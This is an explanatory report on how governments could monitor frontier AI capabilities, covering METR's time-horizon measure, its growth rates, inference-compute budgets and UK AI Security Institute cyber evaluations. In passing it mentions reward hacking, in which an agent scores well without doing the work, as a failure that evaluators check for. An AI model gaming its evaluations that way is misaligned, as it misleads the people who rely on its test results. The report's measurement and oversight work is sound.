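# How governments can monitor AI capabilities: autonomy, tool use, reliability, and early signs of new harms and dependence

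## What is capability monitoring, and why would a government do it?

Capability monitoring is the repeated measurement of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, to inform decisions about rules, budgets, purchases or security. Governments monitor prices in a similar way. Statisticians collect thousands of prices, condense them into an inflation rate and publish it on a schedule, and central banks consider that rate when they set monetary policy. A monitoring office would be a standing government body that repeatedly measures the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and reports what those capabilities imply for policy.

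*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Suppose a test in January shows that an AI system decides 40 of 100 benefit claims correctly. That result alone mostly shows that the system is not ready. If the same test yields 55 in April and 70 in July, the responsible ministry has a reason to ask, before anyone installs such a system, who would be accountable for its mistakes.

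Capability monitoring follows the whole frontier of AI, including abilities that no company has yet turned into a product. Product approval is narrower, since a regulator who approves a medical device decides only whether that product may enter the market. A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, is closer to monitoring. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) points out that a sandbox provides information about a single product in a controlled setting and is unlikely to reveal much about effects across a market. Incident records cover only harm that has already happened and that somebody chose to report.

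Investment totals and patent counts measure the effort put into AI. They can rise for years while systems gain no new abilities, and they can miss real advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, found that recent improvements have increasingly come from refinements after a model's initial training and from extra computing when the model is used. Patent records may not show either kind of improvement.

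### The basic terms, in one housing application

A tenant applying for housing support might send the council a form, three payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter from the landlord. A caseworker then works out whether the household qualifies and for how much.

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to turn an input into an output. If the caseworker pastes the documents and the eligibility rules into a model, it can produce a summary or a draft decision. Models handle text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a file of 3,000 words comes to about 4,000 tokens. Usage and cost are also counted in tokens, which makes it easier to work out what a case costs.

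A model alone cannot look up the tenant's earnings or send a letter. It needs tools, which are software it can call to read or change something outside itself, such as the council's income records, an email account or a payment service. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies these tools, along with memory and standing instructions. With a scaffold, the model becomes an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer.

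In the housing case, the scaffold first passes the model the application and an instruction to decide it. The model produces a request to open the income record. The scaffold runs the request and returns the result. The model's next output compares the record with the payslips, flags a missing month and includes a request to send the tenant a letter. This loop continues until the model produces a decision or the agent reaches the council's limit on steps or tokens.

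A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A monitoring office might collect 200 old applications that experienced caseworkers have already decided, run the agent on them, and count how often its decisions match theirs. An agent that matches 170 of them scores 85%. The score applies to both the model and the setup it was tested in, since the same model without access to the income records might do far worse. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". They also describe an evaluation gap, meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. For example, 200 tidy old files will include few applicants who lie, send a photograph of a crumpled payslip, or write in a language the caseworkers do not read.

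### The 2021 proposal and what it left out

When Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark wrote, governments did not yet use such measures systematically to govern AI. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer that a monitoring office would have reason to watch. They noted that governments had lacked the means to respond in time as private firms such as Clearview AI spread facial recognition widely, "deepfake" techniques for manipulating video developed, and biased vision and language systems went into use. Yet the underlying technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade. Officials learned about AI largely by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and too ad hoc, while researchers were openly publishing papers, datasets and benchmark scores. In their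 view, much of the information already existed, but governments lacked the capacity to collect and interpret it continuously.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test systems already in use for bias, robustness in different environments and potential misuse. Their worked example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM responded by updating its systems. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark classed both exercises as periodic audits and asked for a continuous stream of results, because companies keep updating their products and a system that passed last year may not pass now.

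The proposal also called for monitoring capabilities still in development through benchmark results, publication counts and inputs such as computing power and data, with closer study of fields that matter to a particular government, such as medical diagnosis and national security. One suggestion was to compare systems' scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition, with their scores on harder variants that researchers have built. One variant uses natural photographs that systems often mislabel, and another uses cartoons, sculptures and similar renditions. The comparison would show whether systems were improving on the standard test faster than they were becoming reliable outside it, which a single score could not show.

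The paper claims six uses for all this:

- checking that deployed systems conform to regulation, including after updates
- ranking products publicly, much as energy labels do, so that vendors compete on fairness or efficiency
- giving impact assessments common methods that industry has not written for itself
- comparing one country's AI research and industry with another's
- directing research money to areas that need it
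- warning early of new risks and opportunities

The paper does not test these arguments. IBM's response to Gender Shades is some evidence that published measurements change what vendors do. The support for early warning, the use closest to capability monitoring, is weaker. One part is an argument made in hindsight, that officials who followed benchmark scores could have foreseen the commercial spread of face recognition. The other is research showing that language models improve in a regular way as developers use more computing power on them.

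Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to set the objectives and keep control of the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, indexes and search tools), while universities and companies could take on parts that need deeper technical expertise. They argued that in-house work would fit policy questions better, train officials who could then advise other departments, and make the state less dependent on third parties. Without such an effort, they expected the private sector to fund measurement schemes that suited narrow commercial interests. They thought their proposal was most likely to fail if the measurement body lacked connections to the right parts of government and so produced figures that were of no use for any specific decision. They therefore advised starting with small pilots, each designed for a clear policy need and with identified officials waiting for the results.

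In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the idea of government capability monitoring for the UK and found that the many existing efforts to track AI were patchy. A pair of investors and a team at Stanford University each published an annual overview, parts of which could go out of date quickly. The research group Epoch kept a database of more than 500 models but relied on what developers made public, so it missed unreleased systems. The AI Incident Database drew on news stories and user reports, so it probably captured conspicuous failures more often than small, pervasive ones. Benchmarks measured performance on discrete tasks but provided little information about effects on people, and a model could score highly simply because the test material had been in its training data. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, then its flagship model, without disclosing its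 size, hardware, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety.

That last case undercuts part of the 2021 diagnosis. Whittlestone and Clark had assumed that governments could learn most of what they needed from open research and from using products as ordinary customers, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal property. Once developers stop publishing, being able to read the open literature is not enough. The Institute therefore stressed government powers that a think tank lacks, such as requiring standardised disclosure and receiving commercially sensitive information as a trusted intermediary.

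It also noted that if a housing agent, a diagnostic aid and a tutoring product all run on the same model, separate regulators would each have to assess it, and their demands on its developer would overlap and might conflict. The Institute proposed a central body with direct relationships to developers, and one of the pilots it suggested was for government to ask for notice of large training runs. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone, had outlined a similar voluntary scheme in June 2023, in which developers would report capability evaluations and computing requirements to the government before and during deployment.

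Governments have since built bodies that test frontier models, including the UK AI Security Institute, but calls for more regular measurement continue. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for ongoing monitoring instead of one-off compliance exercises. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that developers should be required to report AI capabilities.

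### From capability to harm or dependence

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions track how long AI systems can work autonomously, which tools they can use, what they gain from extra computing during use, and how reliable they are in each domain. The purpose is to detect when new forms of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible. Xavier has not tried out this framework.

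Before a capability seen in a test can have consequences, it must become cheap and reliable enough to use, and somebody must delegate work to an AI system that has it. Delegating means giving the system tasks and checking some, all or none of the results. This may lead to harm or to dependence, a state in which losing the system would cause serious disruption because no adequate substitute is ready.

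The sequence can break at any step. An agent that decides housing claims in laboratory tests may never be deployed, because it fails when a payslip is missing or because the tokens for a difficult case cost more than an hour of a caseworker's time. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because systems that excel at some hard tasks fail at others that look simpler, such as recovering from a basic error during a long task.

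An AI agent may go unused even if it is cheap and reliable. The law may require an official to make the decision, or software may be unable to access the council's income records. Xavier draws on research into digital government to argue that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their structures, governance and culture, and such changes take time. Criminals do not have to follow procurement rules, and a fraudster who sends ten thousand messages can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a housing office. But criminals face obstacles too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that whether a new capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders depends on real-world barriers to exploitation as well as on technical potential.

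Delegation need not end badly either. If caseworkers check decisions before they take effect and tenants can appeal, many errors will stay small. If the council keeps enough trained staff to process claims by hand, an outage will only be a nuisance. But both protections can weaken. People tend to rely on automated systems without checking them enough, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes how shared data pipelines and other integrated infrastructure make it hard for a government to leave a supplier.

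The main reason to watch the start of the sequence is that by the time dependence is obvious, the trained staff may have gone and the remedies are at their most expensive. Some remedies are slow in any case. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work.

Delegation is also hard to observe from outside. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for it indirectly by running an AI-text detector over public documents from ten government-related sources. Four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing by 2026, compared with baselines near zero in 2021. These results suggest that officials draft with AI, but not whether they have delegated any decisions to it. A capability test is more direct, if the office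 can access the model.

Many early warnings will come to nothing, and *The Closing Window* acknowledges that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends "monitor-and-adapt", an approach already used in American defence planning and Dutch flood protection. Because experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, a government should prepare capacities that would be useful in many possible futures and adjust as observations come in. The same paper makes clear that this approach is weaker if capabilities emerge abruptly, because even frequent tests may then give little notice.

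How much a government should do based on a test result alone depends on the potential harm. For dangerous capabilities with security implications, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments act mainly on demonstrated capability, without waiting for wide deployment. A rising score on housing claims hardly calls for that, but it does justify finding out which councils are considering buying an agent to process them, deciding who would hear appeals, and keeping enough caseworkers to do the job by hand.

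## How long a task can an AI agent finish alone?

Of the quantities Xavier wants public institutions to track, the length of task an agent can finish without help has been measured the longest. Most of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is shorter.

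A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Processing 1,000 housing claims that each take a caseworker an hour is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the council could share the claims out among many people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated computer system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on remembering what has already failed.

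### How METR arrives at the number

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one of the longest. The task is to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, and the instructions run to 3,000 words. A program scores the results, so each task must specify in advance what counts as correct.

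Next, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one tester needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for quality.

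METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. The runs have limits on time and tokens, which can affect the result. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which the agent gets a good score without doing the work. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

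p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^(b / ln 2))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the slope. The slope describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by e^(−b). Once METR has fitted h and b for a model, it can read the 50% and 80% points off the curve.

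Critics attack this method most for its use of human time. Marcus and Davis call it a flawed premise, and human time is certainly a loose proxy for difficulty. A person may need a whole day for a job because it involves a lot of routine code, and ten minutes for one that depends on a single insight. There is also some evidence that models' success does not fall with task length as regularly as the curve assumes. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four hours. For most of OpenAI's GPT models, success fell more regularly with length.

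The testers are another weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a real job, because the testers start each task with little context. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

How much errors in the human times matter depends on whether the reader needs the length of the horizon or its growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the growth rate would be unchanged. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would distort the growth rate too, and METR has the fewest actual timings for the longest tasks.

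### What a 50% figure leaves out

An AI agent's measured time horizon can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Those two points determine the slope. The odds of success fall from four to one at 27 minutes to even at 289 minutes, a span of log2(289/27), or about 3.4, doublings. So b is ln 4 divided by 3.4, or about 0.4, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by roughly a third.

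On the same curve, the task length falls to about seven minutes for a 90% success rate and just under two minutes for 95%. For 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, the 289 minutes must be halved between 11 and 12 times (ln 99 divided by 0.4), which leaves about seven seconds.

The seven-second figure is extrapolated from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, extended far beyond the region that determines its shape, and this model belongs to the family whose results fit the curve poorly. The true 99% point might be much longer. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If two tasks in 100 are impossible because of a mistake in the scoring program, a perfect agent scores 98%.

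The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace. Over short periods, though, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

The example shows why a public service should not read "nearly five hours" as the amount of work it can hand over to an agent. If, purely for illustration, this curve held for housing claims and a caseworker needed 27 minutes for each, the agent would get 2,000 of 10,000 claims wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to find the errors. If officials have to redo every claim to find them, the agent has saved them no work. A 50% figure is more informative about misuse, where someone can discard the failures and keep what works.

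Even there, repeated attempts may not help. METR examined how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, performed on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. An agent with a 50% success rate may therefore be unable to do some tasks at all, and a monitoring office would want to know what those tasks have in common.

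### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The results in the table below for Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and earlier models come from that exercise. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling tasks and runs from its data many times, fitting the curve to each sample, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the estimates.

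| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
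| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a fitting penalty that discourages extreme slopes. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate the correction, while Cotra gave hers two days after it. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes, a small change compared with its interval of under three hours to over twelve.

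The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it cannot in order to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours and one with a true horizon of 100 hours would both complete most of METR's tasks, so the results would barely distinguish them. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

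When METR added Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR puts 31 of the suite's 228 tasks at eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. The previous suite had 14 tasks that long, six of them timed, so the January expansion added long tasks without increasing the number that people had timed. The expansion still helped, lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

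In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over Mythos Preview by arguing that the model had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about the stricter measures, and a monitoring office should publish them alongside the 50% figure, but they solve the problem only briefly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as about four hours, and two more doublings would bring that to 16 hours as well.

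A government that relied on METR alone would also lack time horizons for some models. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-August 2026 the latest addition was still Mythos Preview, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a time horizon.

### How fast the horizon is growing

The doubling time is how long the best horizon among frontier models takes to double. METR estimated it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the difference seems to be real acceleration, and part comes from the choice of tasks. METR's old task suite had given 165 days since 2023, so the new suite shortened the doubling time by about 20% for the same models. It lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate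 for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The choice among these rates makes a large difference to a forecast. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 40 hours, a working week, takes log2(40/12), or about 1.74, doublings. The table shows when the frontier would reach 40 hours at each rate, counting from early February 2026. It includes a doubling time of 122 days, or four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned as a possible pace for 2024. The last column starts from 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6.

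| Doubling time | 40 hours reached, starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| 122 days | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |

If the upper estimate of 66 hours is right, the frontier had already passed 40 hours by February. Uncertainty about where the frontier stood in February therefore widens the range of dates as much as uncertainty about the trend does. A ministry deciding when to have an appeals process ready would do better to use the whole range than any single date in it.

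Cotra had made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 still led. The long-run trend implied that agents would finish tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster growth, setting her median at 24 hours and giving a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

METR published a new report with a revised task suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that affect the speed of AI research, and its full title adds that those abilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which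 summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, and a working week is almost exactly the task length expected by then if it had doubled every 122 days from 12 hours in February. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the trend because the figure is second-hand and rounded, it comes from a different set of tasks, and the February starting point was so uncertain that several other doubling times would also have fitted.

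### From test tasks to real work

All of these horizons describe mainly software work, which a housing office does very little of. In 2025, METR studied other domains, using tests such as self-driving and operating a computer and a method that can work with less detailed data. It reports similar exponential trends but different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A housing office could therefore reasonably suspect that AI agents are also improving quickly at housing claims, but it could not tell from METR's chart whether the current horizon for a claim is two minutes or two days.

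The tasks are also tidier than most work. Agents do not have to cooperate or compete with other agents, they rarely have to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake is rarely penalised. Automatic scoring also rules out many tasks that call for judgement about what counts as a good result. Witkin quotes these limits from METR itself, so he mainly objects to how much people conclude from the chart. He goes too far in saying it reveals almost nothing of substance, since the same tests separate GPT-4 from Opus 4.5 by a factor of about 90. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

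For the November report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is easier in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models may therefore remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at checkable ones, even as the headline time horizon grows.

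In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", a measure that uses neither a pass mark nor human time. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the trial, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it called the number very uncertain. Six models then had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above its horizon, a model achieved less than a human would for the same money. The trial covered only one contest, but a finance ministry would find a measure in dollars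 easier to use than one in hours.

Evidence from actual workplaces is scarce, and the most detailed comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

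A rough calculation with METR's formula, using the middle of each band to represent the whole band, suggests that the 50% horizon on this work grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve flattened as it shifted toward longer tasks. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands that OpenAI reported. Still, they are consistent with the analysis by Naam, who puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

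Naam calculates that those extrapolations are 33 times the workplace figures at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. He says a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR bases its times on, so an hour of an OpenAI researcher's work could count as up to ten hours on METR's scale. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three to four times, which the messiness of real tasks might well explain. His benchmark figures are also estimates from a general capability index, not measured horizons.

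Doing a whole job is still harder, because a job consists of many tasks, most of which involve other people. An experienced caseworker also knows things about the local landlords that no file contains. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. A monitoring office can use METR's chart to estimate how soon a test result will be out of date. At a doubling time of four months, a year-old result describes agents with an eighth of the present horizon. To measure how well agents perform in its own field, the office would have to time caseworkers on real claims, including ones with missing payslips, and run the agents on the same files.

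## How does the computing spent on a task change the result?

An office that runs agents on real housing claims has to decide when to stop them. It usually sets a token budget, the largest number of tokens an agent may use on one task. The budget caps inference-time computing, which is the computing a finished model uses while it works. Somebody has to pay for this computing on every claim, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

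A model can use extra tokens to write out intermediate steps. It may misjudge a household's income if it has to decide immediately. If it first converts each weekly payslip to a monthly figure, each line it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can make several easier judgements instead of one hard one. An agent can also keep working in one long attempt, checking its total against a bank statement and reopening the income record if the two disagree. Or the council can run ten separate attempts at the same claim and choose among the results. Researchers call the long attempt serial and the separate ones parallel.

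Long attempts eventually exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many scaffolds deal with this by compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the attempt and continues from the summary.

### A score is one point on a curve

Suppose an agent can use up to 10 million tokens on each of five claims. It decides four correctly, after 400,000, 900,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and never solves the fifth, so it scores 80%. An office that stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have reported 40% for the same agent.

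McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, draw the whole curve from such runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i (on most tasks, 1 for success and 0 for failure), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if the run reached that score within t tokens and zero otherwise. One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget. The scores for smaller budgets are approximate because an agent that knows its budget may choose a different strategy (METR, 2026).

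The final score is a fair summary of what that model and scaffold can do if the curve flattens well before the limit, but it is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising at the limit.

### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, this distinction made little practical difference in tests of hacking ability. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of long tasks or could not recover from failures. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that models released since November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to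 the success rate.

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI extended the work to seven benchmarks. Their technical paper covers five of those benchmarks and six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with ten runs of each model on each task. The table compares the budgets other evaluators usually publish with the study's larger budgets. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

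| Benchmark | Material | Usual token budget | Largest tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
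| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the public account that followed in July, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This gain is larger than the small software gains described earlier mostly because the starting points differ. A limit of 1 million tokens cuts off many software tasks, while the most generous published budgets already produce nearly the same results as 10 million or 30 million tokens. AISI also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens. These percentages are probably relative increases, since the average gain on that exam was only 11.9 points even from a starting budget of 64,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is unreliable because it is based on twelve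 problems.

The other two benchmarks test hacking. One is a suite of 71 short exercises. The other, *The Last Ones*, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. On the short exercises, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models did better still with more than 100 million.

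AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human needs, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens grow as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore requires twice the tokens if the exponent is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 0.7.

In AISI's illustration, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a one-week task takes billions. Those figures rise much faster than the exponent allows. If a minute's work took 5,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 would give 300,000 for an hour and 12 million for a 40-hour week. AISI has not yet published the underlying analysis, so an office should measure its own tasks before using the exponent or these examples to set budgets.

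Both versions imply that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured time horizon. On AISI's short cyber exercises, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the best models' from roughly two hours to 14.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trend was steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of this advantage came from solving new tasks and succeeding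 more consistently, while token savings were uneven. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate time horizons, according to an AISI explanation that METR quotes. The 14-hour estimate therefore probably depends on the few tasks that the best models still fail, and is less certain than the finding that the budget matters a great deal.

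### Why feedback seems to matter

HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens barely improved them. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run faulty code, read the error message and try again, but it may get no sign that its medical advice is incomplete.

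McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by telling agents, in half the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, attempts after the first added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks, including HealthBench, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation. On HealthBench, the models may lack the medical knowledge, or the scoring program may miss improvements.

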